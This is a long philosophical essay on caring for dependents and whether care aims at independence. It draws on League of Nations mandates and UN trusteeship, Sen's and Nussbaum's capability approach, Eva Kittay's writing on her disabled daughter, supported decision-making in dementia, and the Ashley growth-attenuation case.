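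Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill compared such rule to leading-strings, the reins that parents used to steady a toddler. He accepted them only as "a means of gradually training the people to walk alone". Mill used the image to defend ruling adults, though Locke had used the similar image of swaddling clothes to show that a parent's rule is no model for a king's. Mill warned in the same book that one people might keep another as "a human cattle farm", but he gave the ruled people no way to establish that they could already govern themselves.

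After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire and wrote Mill's idea into international law. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations described the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world as "a sacred trust of civilisation". "Advanced nations" would govern them under mandates from the League. The Covenant ranked the territories by their supposed readiness. The former Ottoman lands could expect independence once they could stand alone. South West Africa, at the other end of the scale, went to South Africa, which could govern it under South African law as part of its own territory.

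Article 22 also required the League to treat the wishes of the former Ottoman communities as a principal consideration when choosing who would govern them. An American commission toured Syria in 1919 and reported strong opposition to French rule. France received the mandate anyway, drove out the Arab government in Damascus in 1920, and did not withdraw its last troops until 1946.

Britain, by contrast, told the League that Iraq was ready well before some members of its Mandates Commission were convinced. Iraq became independent in 1932, under a treaty that let Britain keep its air bases. The next year Iraqi troops massacred Assyrian villagers, members of a minority whose safety had worried the commission. Governing Iraq had been expensive, and Britain could keep much of what it wanted there without governing it. Britain therefore had a self-interested reason to declare Iraq ready, like a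 father who wants his son to move out so that he can rent the room.

A guardian that alone decides when its dependent is ready can keep finding it unready until it no longer benefits from ruling. Its stated aim of independence is very weak evidence of its intentions, because a guardian that never meant to leave would state the same aim. The guardian may also control the evidence of readiness. If it runs the schools and fills the senior posts with its own people, it can cite the shortage of trained locals as a reason to stay.

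### What dates, inspectors and petitions changed

The United Nations replaced mandates with trusteeship. The new system covered ten former mandates and Somaliland, which Italy had lost in the Second World War. The Charter committed trustees to promoting progress towards "self-government or independence", taking account of the inhabitants' freely expressed wishes. A Trusteeship Council, in which countries that governed trust territories had no majority, examined annual reports, sent missions to the territories and accepted petitions directly. The League's commission had never inspected a mandate, and inhabitants had to send it their complaints through the government they were complaining about.

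Only Somaliland had an independence date from the start. Italy returned as trustee, but the General Assembly had decided that the territory would become independent after ten years, whatever Italy thought of its progress. It became independent in July 1960, five months early. With a fixed date, as with a fixed age of majority, the guardian gains nothing by finding its ward unready. The deadline also gave Italy a reason to train Somali officials quickly.

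Outside inspectors also mattered, although they did not judge readiness well. A mission that visited Tanganyika in 1954 suggested it could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain thought this was too fast and objected to a timetable. The next year Julius Nyerere, who led the main independence movement, went to New York to put its case to the Council. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, more than a decade earlier than the mission had estimated.

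We can't credit the Council with all of this. Britain gave up Nigeria in 1960 and Uganda in 1962, though neither was a trust territory. Nationalist movements, the cost of empire and the example of countries that were already free probably mattered more. The missions and petitions did make trustees explain themselves in public to people who didn't share their interests. In *The Guardians* (2015), the historian Susan Pedersen similarly argues that the League's system mattered more for the publicity it created than for any improvement in how the territories were governed.

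Publicity did little to restrain a trustee that was strongly committed to a policy. The United States held the Marshall Islands in trust and tested nuclear weapons there. In 1954, after fallout from a hydrogen bomb had burned people on inhabited islands, Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations to have the tests stopped. The United States expressed regret but continued testing until 1958.

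In December 1960 the UN General Assembly stopped treating readiness as a condition for independence. It adopted Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States. According to the resolution, a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". On this view, a people is entitled to govern itself even if it does so badly, just as Darwall thinks a grown daughter is entitled to make her own decision about her broccoli, even a bad one.

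People who object that readiness matters, and that independence came too soon, often cite the Congo. When Belgium left in June 1960, there were very few Congolese university graduates and no Congolese army officers, and the army mutinied within days. But Belgium had ruled the Congo for more than fifty years and had decided for most of that time how many Congolese would go to university. When a Belgian professor proposed a thirty-year plan for independence in 1955, many Belgians thought him reckless. Ten more years of the same rule might have left the Congo still unprepared and given Belgium more reasons to stay.

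Preparation may still be useful under the resolution, and a trustee could begin training judges and engineers the day it agreed to leave. The resolution separates helping people become able to govern themselves from deciding whether they may, which guardians had combined. Donors can still help a country that no longer needs anyone's permission to govern itself, though conditional loans, such as those Ellerman discusses, can give them some of the power guardians had to grant or refuse that permission.

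South Africa refused to place South West Africa under trusteeship. The General Assembly declared the mandate terminated in 1966, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that South Africa was obliged to leave, but it stayed until 1990.

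## What a dependent should grow toward according to the capability approach

Donors who no longer judge whether a country is ready to govern itself still have to decide what their help is for. Many have measured its success by income, which the Indian economist Amartya Sen thought was a mistake. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) compares two poor men, one of whom earns more and eats more than the other. But he also has a parasite and a high metabolic rate, so he is worse nourished, and nobody would say that he lives better. Sen concludes that we should look at what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities, and treat money and goods as means to these.

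On the capability approach, a carer who wants what is good for a dependent should want her to have more real opportunities. This differs from wanting her to be independent, because someone else's help can also give her an opportunity.

### From goods to capabilities

Sen set out the idea formally in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, restate his notation and illustrate the idea with two bicycle owners, one of whom has a disability. In the version used here, the owners are Nina and Rosa, Rosa can't use her legs, and neither woman has another way of getting around.

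- xᵢ is the collection of goods that person i has. Each woman has a bicycle.
- c converts goods into their characteristics. A bicycle can carry a rider quickly, whoever owns it.
- fᵢ is the way person i uses those characteristics. She chooses it from Fᵢ, the set of ways open to her.
- bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) is the result, a list of her functionings, meaning the things she actually does or is, such as being at the library or being well nourished.

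Nina can ride to the shop, ride to the library or leave the bicycle in the shed. Rosa can only leave hers in the shed. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings she could achieve, using any goods she could get (Xᵢ) in any way open to her:

Qᵢ = {fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) : fᵢ in Fᵢ and xᵢ in Xᵢ}

If we consider only where each woman can be on a Saturday afternoon, Nina's set is {home, shop, library} and Rosa's is {home}. If both spend the afternoon at home, their functionings are the same, but only Nina could have gone out. Sen often made this point by comparing a man who starves with a man who fasts, who also goes hungry but could have eaten.

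The notation shows why some help fails. A second bicycle would give Rosa more goods without enlarging her capability set. A handcycle, which the rider pedals with her arms, would add trips to the shop and the library if she learned to ride it and the road were smooth enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* credits the approach with recognizing how differently people turn the same resources into opportunities.

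A neighbour with a car could also add the library to Rosa's set by driving her there. The formula doesn't distinguish between the handcycle and the lift, though only the handcycle would make her independent. So a carer who aims at capability has a reason to prefer the handcycle only if the lifts are less dependable or have some drawback for Rosa that the handcycle doesn't.

To say whether Rosa's life has improved overall, we have to weigh her functionings against each other. *Sen on well being* (2011) quotes a passage in which Sen represents this with a valuation function, vᵢ, which turns a list of functionings into one number. He doubts that we usually need exact weights. If the handcycle gets Rosa to the library and takes nothing away, she is better off on any weighting. If learning to use it means giving up her choir, the weights matter, but a rough idea of how much she values singing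 may be enough.

### Well-being without agency

Sen also distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which concerns all her goals, including those that do her no good. Someone who fights successfully for a cause and dies for it has achieved a great deal as an agent without a corresponding gain in well-being.

An old man in an excellent care home might eat well, have a warm room and see a doctor every week, while his children control his money and his visitors. He would like to give a third of his savings to the union he once led, and to have visits from a woman his children dislike, but they allow neither. He does very well on food, warmth and health but badly on agency, and better food would not make up for that. Sen holds in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* that neither the well-being perspective nor the agency perspective can subsume the other.

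The old man's gift to the union is a problem for the claim that care aims at autonomy, because the gift may not be good for him. He would be disappointed if he couldn't make it, but he wants to make it to strengthen the union, not to avoid disappointment. A carer concerned only with his well-being might reasonably refuse to let him. Either caring for someone includes caring about his aims, or the reason to let him give the money away comes from respect rather than from care, as Darwall would probably say.

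His children could also send the money themselves without telling him. The union would be stronger, as he wished, but he would have done nothing to bring it about. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen distinguishes between a person's aims being achieved and her achieving them through her own efforts. A capable enough carer could fulfil all of a dependent's aims and leave him with nothing to do.

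A carer who always chooses what the dependent would have chosen still takes away his chance to choose. *Human Rights and Capabilities* similarly argues that sentencing someone without a proper trial can violate his rights, whatever a fair trial would have decided. Basu and López-Calva report an argument by Sen and James Foster that choosing is itself a functioning. If so, a man who picks a blue room from among four has achieved more than a man who ends up in the same room without choosing it.

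### Nussbaum's three kinds of capability

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum worked with Sen and then developed her own version of the approach. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she divides capabilities into three kinds. Basic capabilities, such as a newborn's capacity to learn to speak, are the innate equipment people need to develop more advanced abilities. Internal capabilities are those developed abilities. A combined capability is an internal one together with surroundings in which the person can use it. A journalist under a dictatorship may be able to write a critical article, but she lacks the combined capability to speak freely if the police would arrest her for it.

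Teaching builds internal capabilities, but a dependent may also need the carer to stop holding them back. Mrs Fidget's daughter was evidently able to ride and dance long before her mother died, but she lacked the combined capability because her mother stood in her way.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
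- practical reason
- affiliation
- living in relation to other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

The capability on Nussbaum's list that comes closest to independence is probably practical reason, the ability to form a view of what is good and to plan one's life. Managing without help is not on the list. Nussbaum gives a special place to practical reason and to affiliation, the ability to live with and for other people and to have their respect, because she thinks both "organize and suffuse" the other capabilities. A patient who eats from a tray at an hour the hospital has picked is nourished. If he decides what to cook and invites a friend, the meal is also part of a life he directs. Since affiliation matters as much as planning, a person who outgrew her need for anyone's company would have lost something central.

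### Enough, not as much as the helper

Nussbaum asks governments to bring every citizen above a threshold level of each capability. Plenty of one does not make up for too little of another, so a government cannot take away people's right to vote and compensate them with better hospitals. For most capabilities on her list, reaching the threshold means having enough, regardless of how much other people have.

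In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum argues that people need only an adequate level of most capabilities. A house can be adequate, for example, even if it is much smaller than the neighbour's. She makes an exception for political, religious and civil liberties, which she considers adequate only if they are equal, because giving some citizens half a vote would mark them as worth less than the others. In these terms, a dependent needs the same status as the carer but only a threshold level of most abilities.

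Even a fixed threshold can become more expensive to reach as a society grows richer. Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but in his own day a labourer in most of Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Sen takes this to mean that the same capability, appearing in public without shame, requires more goods in a richer society. Similarly, if Rosa's neighbours grow richer and all start paying by phone, and the village shop stops taking cash as a result, Rosa needs a phone to buy bread.

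Nussbaum has debated with Eva Kittay what the threshold means for people with severe cognitive disabilities, and she has extended the approach to animals.

### What carers may require of children

Nussbaum normally wants governments to secure a capability for adults and leave the functioning to their choice. A woman with enough food may fast, and one with the right to vote may stay at home on election day. Children are an exception, because a seven-year-old who is offered reading lessons but spends them all looking out of the window will grow up without the capability to read. So Nussbaum thinks governments may require schooling and health care for children.

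Sen has made a similar argument about a child who refuses a measles injection. Giving it to her anyway overrides what she wants now, but the reason may be the freedom it will give her later. This argument justifies less than parents sometimes suppose. It supports requiring a child to learn to read or be vaccinated, because both are useful in nearly any later life, but a father who makes his son practise the violin for three hours a day needs some other argument.

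The exception is hardest to apply near the end of childhood. In 2009 Laura Dekker, a thirteen-year-old Dutch girl, announced that she would sail around the world alone. A court placed her under the supervision of the child protection authorities, partly out of concern for her safety and schooling. It lifted the supervision the next summer, and she finished the voyage in January 2012, aged sixteen. She had spent much of her childhood on boats, and the plan was clearly her own. If the reason to hold her back was to protect her later capability, the court had to weigh missed lessons and the risk of drowning against what she might learn from two years of running her own ship. Her safe return doesn't settle whether she should have gone, since a storm could have changed the outcome.

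### Opportunities that depend on goodwill

Rosa's neighbour now drives her to the library and has never refused her. In *Disadvantage* (2007), the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that such an opportunity may be worth less than it looks. They describe disadvantage as a lack of genuine opportunities for secure functionings, so it depends on how likely a person is to keep what she has, as well as how much she has today. Insecurity also does damage before anything goes wrong. A man who may lose his job any week worries about it, and he may take a second job that leaves him no time with his children.

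In Rosa's case, the damage might be that she agrees with everything the neighbour says about politics. She gets her lift, but gives up some of her freedom to speak her mind in return. If the neighbour has never noticed this, he may sincerely believe that his help does her no harm.

Economists have tried to measure opportunities of this kind. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by Basu and Foster that distinguishes illiterate people who live with someone who can read from those who don't. A man whose daughter reads him his letters is only partly deprived of literacy, because he gets some of its benefits through her. He can lose those benefits if she moves away, and while she lives with him, she can skip a letter from an uncle she dislikes without his knowing.

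If the neighbour's goodwill were permanent, Rosa's lifts could in one sense be secure. Suppose he would fail to turn up one Saturday in a hundred, while a bus, if there were one, would fail on five. She would then be more likely to reach the library with him. Wolff and de-Shalit worry about the risk to a person's functionings, and relying on a friend can sometimes be less risky than relying on a public service.

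But the neighbour's goodwill may not be permanent. If the friendship had a hypothetical 5 percent chance of ending each year, it would have only about a one in three chance of lasting twenty years (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If it ended, Rosa might lose her lifts, her shopping and most of her company in the same week, whereas a cancelled bus disrupts one afternoon. Even if his goodwill lasted, she could lose his help if he had a stroke. A second driver or a legal right to transport would help with all of these risks without requiring her to do anything by herself.

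Suppose we remove the risks too, so that the neighbour will never tire of Rosa, fall ill or die. If she knew this, she would have no reason to fear losing the lifts. But she would still get to the library only because he was willing to take her. People who think freedom means the absence of domination would object to his power over whether she gets there, while people who care only about risk would not.

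### Who writes the list

A carer can take goals from Nussbaum's list, but the list is the work of one philosopher in Chicago. Sen has refused to endorse a list of his own. He accepts lists made for particular purposes, such as measuring poverty, but thinks theorists shouldn't fix one for every society without public discussion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, critics have faulted Sen for deliberately leaving his theory incomplete, and this gap was one motive for Nussbaum's alternative.

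Nussbaum replies that her list is open to revision and deliberately general, so that different societies can specify it in their own ways. A list also gives weak people something to appeal to. If the old man's children can decide which capabilities matter, they may well conclude that warmth and good food are enough.

One way to test a list is to ask people. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark draws on a survey of what ordinary South Africans thought made a good life. The results give capability theorists some support, but Clark also found that people's ideas of a good life overlapped with happiness and owning things more than Sen's distinctions suggest. Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people, and others who worked with them, in Israel and England. Their own list adds being able to do good to others, which is easy to overlook when planning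 for dependents but may be what someone who has received help for years wants most.

Surveys of this kind give a carer a good first guess about a particular person. But Rosa may not like the library, and the neighbour can find out by asking her.

### When protecting capabilities becomes paternalism

Sen argues that someone can value a thing she has learned to be happy without, so departing from people's own happiness or preferences isn't always paternalistic, as some economists suspect it must be. Suppose Rosa says that she would love to go out but has made her peace with staying in. A neighbour who builds her a ramp isn't overriding her judgment, though he would be if she had thought about going out and decided that it didn't matter to her.

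Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, finds a more serious problem within the approach. Its defenders say they promote capabilities as a rule and functionings only as an exception. Working from Nussbaum's own remarks, Claassen identifies five categories of exception that a capability theory can hardly avoid, and argues that some of them tend to expand. For example, Nussbaum wants governments to treat citizens with dignity, not just give them the option of being treated that way. She imagines a government that gives each citizen a penny, which the citizen may keep and be humiliated, or give back and be treated with respect, and she thinks a government should not offer that choice.

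The argument for making an exception for children can also be applied to adults. Suppose the boy with diabetes is now twenty and regularly skips his insulin when he goes drinking. If he carries on, he may lose his eyesight and no longer be able to do many of the things he can do now. His mother could argue that he must have the functioning now, whether he likes it or not, so that he has the capabilities later. This is the same argument as the one for sending a seven-year-old to school, so someone who accepts it for the child needs a reason to reject it for the adult.

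Practical reason, the ability to plan a life, distinguishes the two cases. The child's lessons help her build this ability, while the young man already has it, and his mother would interfere with it by compelling him. This makes compulsion harder to justify but doesn't rule it out, because people also need their health to carry out their plans.

Claassen thinks the outcome depends on three further choices: how high to set the thresholds, how many capabilities to list, and how to treat people who lose capabilities through their own decisions. With a high threshold for health, the mother would have grounds to object to her son's weight as well as his insulin, and with a longer list she could object to his friends. Responsibility is the most difficult choice. If others must restore any capability the son loses, they have a strong reason to stop him from losing it. They can leave him alone more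 easily if he has to live with the results, but then they may have to watch him go blind. Ronald Dworkin's rival theory, which Basu and López-Calva discuss, gives people equal resources and makes them responsible for their own life plans. This avoids much of the paternalism, though equal resources may be of very little use to someone in Rosa's position.

### People who are content with little

Sen argued that deprived people often adjust their desires to what they can expect, until they "have the courage to desire little". His evidence includes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. The widows are unlikely to have been that much healthier. They had probably learned to expect less or to complain less, but the survey can't show which.

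A carer therefore can't take a dependent's contentment as proof that she has enough, but a carer who disregards it can justify nearly anything. Serene Khader addresses this problem in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions bad for her flourishing, and she would probably change it after thinking it over in better conditions.

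Khader also denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. A woman who eats last and least may know that she is hungry but accept less food because she could lose the protection of her husband's family if she quarreled over it. A source of income might help her, where a lecture about her rights would not. People also adapt selectively, so someone who accepts too little food may still have firm views about her children's schooling. Khader concludes that outsiders should work out what needs to change with the people concerned, and should not treat them as unable to judge for themselves.

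Suppose Rosa tells her neighbour that she is happy at home. If she just prefers a quiet house to a library, he has no reason to argue, because that preference doesn't conflict with basic flourishing. If she never leaves the house and sees nobody, he has more reason to wonder, especially if she settled into this when she had no way of going out. He could offer to drive her somewhere for a few Saturdays and see whether she changes her mind, but he should decide beforehand how many Saturdays would be enough. Otherwise, each time she says she would rather stay in, he can tell himself that she hasn't yet seen enough of the world to know.

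## Dependents who will never be independent

Unlike Rosa, who can tell her neighbour that she has seen enough of the library, Sesha Kittay can't communicate in words. She has cerebral palsy, seizures and a severe intellectual disability, and she needs help to walk, wash, dress and eat. Her mother, the American philosopher Eva Kittay, has written about her for decades, at greatest length in *Love's Labor* (1999) and *Learning from My Daughter*. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), Kittay describes Sesha at forty as still capable of growth but almost certain to remain totally dependent.

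The care Sesha receives refutes the necessity version of the claim, that anyone who really cares for a dependent promotes their independence. Her parents and the people they employ have fed her, washed her and kept her company since she was born. They haven't made her independent because nobody could. A defender could restrict the necessity version to dependents who are able to become independent, but it would then not cover people like Sesha, whose carers may have the hardest work.

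### What Sesha's carers aim at

Sesha has changed a good deal without becoming more independent. In their article *Whose Convenience?*, Eva Kittay and her husband Jeffrey deny that their daughter is a perpetual child. As a girl she was completely absorbed by children's songs. As a teenager she picked out Elvis Presley's "Love Me Tender" from a radio playing in the background. By thirty-seven she loved symphonies, especially Beethoven's, and gave the children's songs only a brief look of recognition.

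*Love's Labor* has a chapter named after a remark by Peggy, who looked after Sesha for many years. While trying to get Sesha to keep walking, Peggy realized that Sesha had her own pace and her own interests along the way. "Not my way, Sesha," she said. "Your way. Slowly." Peggy kept teaching her to walk but stopped treating the walk as an exercise to get through.

Good care for Sesha can also have nothing to do with her abilities. Kittay's *Equality, Dignity and Disability* describes Sesha's move into a group home in her early thirties. The director saw a carer wheeling her, wrapped in a towel, from the bathroom to her bedroom along a corridor that male residents and staff also used. Thinking this an affront to Sesha's dignity, she had staff make Sesha a bedroom out of an equipment room further back. The director later told Kittay that around 1960 she had worked in a state institution where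 staff marched ten or twelve naked men at a time into a large room and hosed them down.

Nobody knew whether Sesha minded the corridor. Kittay suggests the director may have thought that any chance Sesha felt ashamed and couldn't say so was enough reason to give her a new bedroom. But Kittay thinks the director may have been right even if Sesha felt nothing, because a person's dignity doesn't depend on her ability to notice an insult. She traces dignity to the care that every surviving human being has received, which she sums up in the phrase "some mother's child". The move gave Sesha no new ability or choice, but it is hard to deny that it was good care.

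Judy Heumann describes independence as making one's own decisions while others do the physical work. Kittay objects that Heumann leaves out people who can't make many decisions and says little about the assistants, such as a woman who washes and dresses her employer every morning for low pay. These assistants have their own lives to run, but they may become instruments of someone else's independence.

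### Kittay and Nussbaum

Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes play, affection and enjoyment of the senses, so it seems better suited to Sesha than theories that base dignity on reason. Kittay calls it a fine list but objects to its use as a norm. Nussbaum had written that some activities are so fundamental that a life with no possibility of them is not fully human. Sesha can't take part in politics or reason about how to plan her life. Nussbaum calls such a life human but tragic, because it can't include some of the capabilities. Kittay answers that she saw a tragedy when she first learned of Sesha's impairments, but has since learned that her daughter can have a very good life.

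Nussbaum reviewed *Love's Labor* in The New York Review of Books in 2001. She agreed that theories of justice had neglected dependence and that independence isn't a condition of dignity. But she thought Kittay went too far in playing down independence as a social goal, and she cited two boys in support. Her nephew Arthur, aged ten, knew a great deal about machines but couldn't be left alone in a shop, and she hoped he would one day hold a job and vote. Jamie Bérubé, who has Down syndrome, answered "Big" when his kindergarten teacher asked the children what they wanted to be when they grew up, while the others gave answers like ballet dancer and fireman.

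A carer who gave up on independence as a goal would fail both boys. Nussbaum therefore wants everyone to have the chance to develop their powers "at whatever level their condition allows". She suggests that even for Sesha, a full life involves freedom, meaning space to exchange love and enjoy light and sound without being confined or mocked.

In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum keeps one list of capabilities and one threshold for everybody, with guardians exercising some capabilities on a person's behalf. She worries that a separate, lower standard for disabled people would let governments stop trying too soon. The institution with the hose probably had very low expectations of its residents. Nussbaum also says that if doctors could cure Sesha's condition and bring her up to the threshold, they should.

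Much of the disagreement goes away if Nussbaum's list of capabilities guides what carers offer and doesn't measure a person's worth. Sesha's teachers can keep offering her new music, and pictures in case she can learn to point to what she wants, without concluding that her life is sad if she never does. But Nussbaum still thinks Sesha is missing something that would be good for her, and Kittay is reluctant to say this of a daughter whose life she knows to be full of joy. Both could be right, since a good life can lack an important good, as most lives do.

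### Dependence as part of every life

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that moral philosophers had written about sick and disabled people as "them", when they should have been describing everyone at some stage of life. We all begin as infants, most of us are seriously ill at some point, and many will be frail for years before they die. He thought we therefore need virtues of acknowledged dependence, such as knowing how to receive help gratefully, as well as the virtues of people who think for themselves.

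MacIntyre wants children to become independent practical reasoners, people who can judge what is good for them and give their reasons. But he thinks they get there only because others look after them without calculating the return, and that adults still need friends to correct their mistakes. He doesn't expect people to repay the same people who cared for them. A woman whose parents raised her may repay the debt by looking after a disabled stranger who will never do anything for her. Kittay accepts much of this but warns against valuing care mainly because it produces reasoners. If that were the point of care, caring for her daughter Sesha, who will never become an independent reasoner, would be a kind of failure.

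Kittay also thinks dependence can be good in itself. She cites the psychologist Carol Gilligan's study of high-school girls, some of whom understood dependence as the opposite of isolation rather than of independence. She also cites the comedian Richard Pryor, who said in an interview that multiple sclerosis was the best thing that had ever happened to him. He had never been able to trust anyone, and he had to learn to once he couldn't cross a room alone.

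Pryor's remark is moving, but he was one man, and a famous one who could presumably pay for help. Many people with the same illness badly want to be able to cross a room alone. MacIntyre's argument is also easy to stretch too far. Dependence is nothing to be ashamed of, since everyone is dependent at times, but like a cold, it can be universal and still be something we try to overcome.

### As much self-direction as the person can have

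These arguments suggest revising the claim to say that, where independence is out of reach, someone who cares for a dependent aims at whatever self-direction the dependent can have. For Sesha, this might mean letting her choose between Elvis and Beethoven. For people with dementia, it can mean much more, though philosophers disagree about how much.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that people who lose the capacity for autonomy should be treated according to their earlier wishes. Suppose a woman who prized her independence above everything wrote that she didn't want doctors to prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She now has it, has forgotten why independence mattered to her, and is delighted whenever her daughter visits. If she gets pneumonia, Dworkin would have her doctors follow what she wrote.

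Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, rejects Dworkin's premise that such patients no longer have the capacity for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that this capacity combines two abilities, and that people with dementia often have one without the other. The first is the ability to value something, and the second is the ability to act on one's values in complicated real-world circumstances. The woman in the example may still value her family while being too confused to telephone her daughter. On Jaworska's view, the first ability is enough to give her present values authority over her treatment, so her carer should treat the pneumonia. The carer should also help her act on those values where she no longer can, for example by dialing her daughter's number.

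Jaworska's view gives care a definite goal under the revised claim, because a carer can promote self-direction in someone who will never again be able to use a telephone. But it requires the carer to tell a person's values from passing wishes. *The problem of value change* reports an objection by Karin Jongsma and her colleagues, who think that people with dementia have only passing wishes, since real values take time and reflection to develop.

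*Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents* (Hirsch, 2023) shows how one might tell a lasting concern from a passing want. Hirsch's example is Martha, aged 75, who can't name the month but regularly takes part in research on Alzheimer's disease. Martha says that she could have refused, "but if I can help myself and others, I will." She seems especially satisfied afterwards and becomes aggressive when staff won't let her take part. Hirsch compares her with a three-year-old who wants sweets at breakfast and soon forgets them, but worries about his hamster for weeks and makes his grandmother promise to check on it. Like the boy's worry about his hamster, Martha's concern lasts and affects her moods and actions. A carer who watches for such patterns could still be wrong, but would have more evidence than a single remark provides.

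Martha's staff also have a reason to say no to the researchers, because she is quite ill on some days. Hirsch thinks the staff have a duty to promote what is left of her autonomy as well as her well-being. They could do this without letting her take part every time, for example by asking the researchers to come on her better days. That would do more for her than a right to sign a consent form she can't understand.

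### Help with deciding

Article 12 of the United Nations disability convention, adopted in 2006, puts a similar idea into law. It says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. This is now called supported decision-making. A traditional guardian decides what is best for the person, while a supporter helps the person reach a decision and get others to respect it.

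*Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* lists some simple ways of supporting people with dementia that studies have found useful. Supporters can use short phrases, allow plenty of time, repeat information the person has forgotten and offer fewer options. Offering fewer options resembles the tutor's narrowing of the next step in a puzzle to a choice between two blocks, and it carries a similar danger. If a son asks his father which of two care homes he would like to move to, the father can choose the home, but the son has already decided that his father will move.

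The committee that oversees the convention said in 2014 that states should replace guardianship with support. When nobody can find out what a person wants, it said, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her best interests. Canada and Australia, however, had stated when they joined the convention that they understood it to permit some decisions on a person's behalf. For Sesha, the best interpretation of her will is hard to distinguish from her best interests. When she has a toothache, others can interpret her will about root canal treatment only by supposing that she would like the pain to stop, which is also best for her.

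The difference matters for people who can say more, and practice lags behind the law. Sussman, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Priorities for supported decision‐making with persons with dementia identified by lived experts* that people with dementia are often still left out of the decisions that matter most to them.

### Keeping abilities that would otherwise go

Much good care for old people does not increase what they can do. Suppose a man with dementia can do twelve everyday tasks in January, such as shaving and making tea. With patient help, he can still do nine a year later. With brisk help from someone who does everything for him, he would have been able to do only five. The patient carer has preserved four abilities, but the man's family can see only that he has lost three. The sign version is difficult to use here because we would have to compare the man with how he would have been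 under different care, which nobody can observe.

The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed staff and residents in nursing homes in the 1970s and 1980s. Staff usually paid no attention when a resident did something like dressing herself, but if she waited for help, they came and talked to her while they gave it. So residents who wanted company had a reason to do less for themselves. The staff may have meant no harm, since they saw helping people as their job, and dressing someone is quicker than waiting while she dresses herself.

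A carer can fail the standard in the revised claim even when the dependent will never be independent, for example by doing up all the buttons every day for a woman who could manage most of them, or by switching off someone's Beethoven because the staff prefer the football. But the phrase "as much as the person can have" lets a carer who underestimates someone meet the standard too easily. Mrs Fidget could have said that she let her delicate daughter do as much as a delicate girl could. The political theorist Laura Back argues that those who can't speak for themselves need other people besides their main carer to interpret them. A music therapist, a brother and an inspector may each notice something that a devoted mother has missed.

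The revised claim also describes only part of good care. It does not cover the nurse who turns an unconscious man's pillow, or Sesha's new bedroom.

### The Ashley treatment

In 2006 two doctors in Seattle, Daniel Gunther and Douglas Diekema, published a paper on limiting the growth of children with profound disabilities. Their patient was a six-year-old girl whom newspapers soon called Ashley. According to The Nation's *Judge Not?*, her brain had stopped developing at about three months. She smiled and seemed to like music and, at times, to recognize her family, but she could barely move and would never speak. At her parents' request and with the hospital ethics committee's approval, doctors removed her uterus and breast buds and gave her high doses of oestrogen to stop her growth. Her parents expected her to reach about 4 feet 5 inches and 75 pounds, instead of 5 feet 6 inches and 125 pounds.

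Ashley's parents wrote that they had her growth limited and her uterus and breast buds removed for her comfort, not their own convenience. If she stayed small, they could go on lifting her into the bath, taking her on trips and holding her on the sofa, and she would be less likely to get bedsores from lying still. Without a uterus she would have no menstrual pain, and without breasts she would be more comfortable in her wheelchair straps. The family also had a history of breast cancer. Gunther and Diekema argued that size is one of the main obstacles to looking after children like Ashley at home. Time's *Pillow Angel Ethics, Part 2* summarizes their view that she wouldn't suffer socially from being short, because she would never have a job or a romance.

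Keeping Ashley small is surprisingly hard to fault under the revised claim. She couldn't have walked at any height, so it took away no ability she would have used. If it meant more outings and more time with people she liked, it gave her more of the life that was open to her. Her parents held back only her body, unlike Mrs Fidget, who held back a daughter who could ride and dance. Anyone who is sure that Ashley's parents wronged her will need a reason other than the revised claim.

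One possible reason is that they might have been mistaken about her. Imagine a boy who is as immobile as Ashley but has an ordinary mind. Nobody would stunt him to make him easier to lift, however much he enjoyed outings, because he might want to look like an adult, have a lover, or have children. The case for treating Ashley differently rests on a prediction, made when she was six, that she would never want any of these things. The doctors had good grounds for the prediction, but they couldn't reverse the operations if it proved wrong.

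Kittay and Kittay wouldn't have chosen the treatment for Sesha, who is much like Ashley. They think Sesha came to know and feel things that no child does partly through her adult body, and they cherish that body as it is. They admit they can't say whether Sesha cherishes it too. They decline to judge what was best for Ashley or her parents, whose situation they knew only from the media. In *Forever Small* (2011), Kittay later examined the ethics of the procedure, drawing on her experience as Sesha's mother.

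In a second objection, Bad Cripple (2013), a blog on disability, points out that a smaller body may be easier to look after but does nothing about the more serious problems that people with profound disabilities face. A hoist, a wider bathroom and a paid assistant would have dealt with much of the lifting without altering Ashley. Her parents could reply that a hoist can't hold her on the sofa, and that they couldn't make other people pay for an assistant for the next fifty years.

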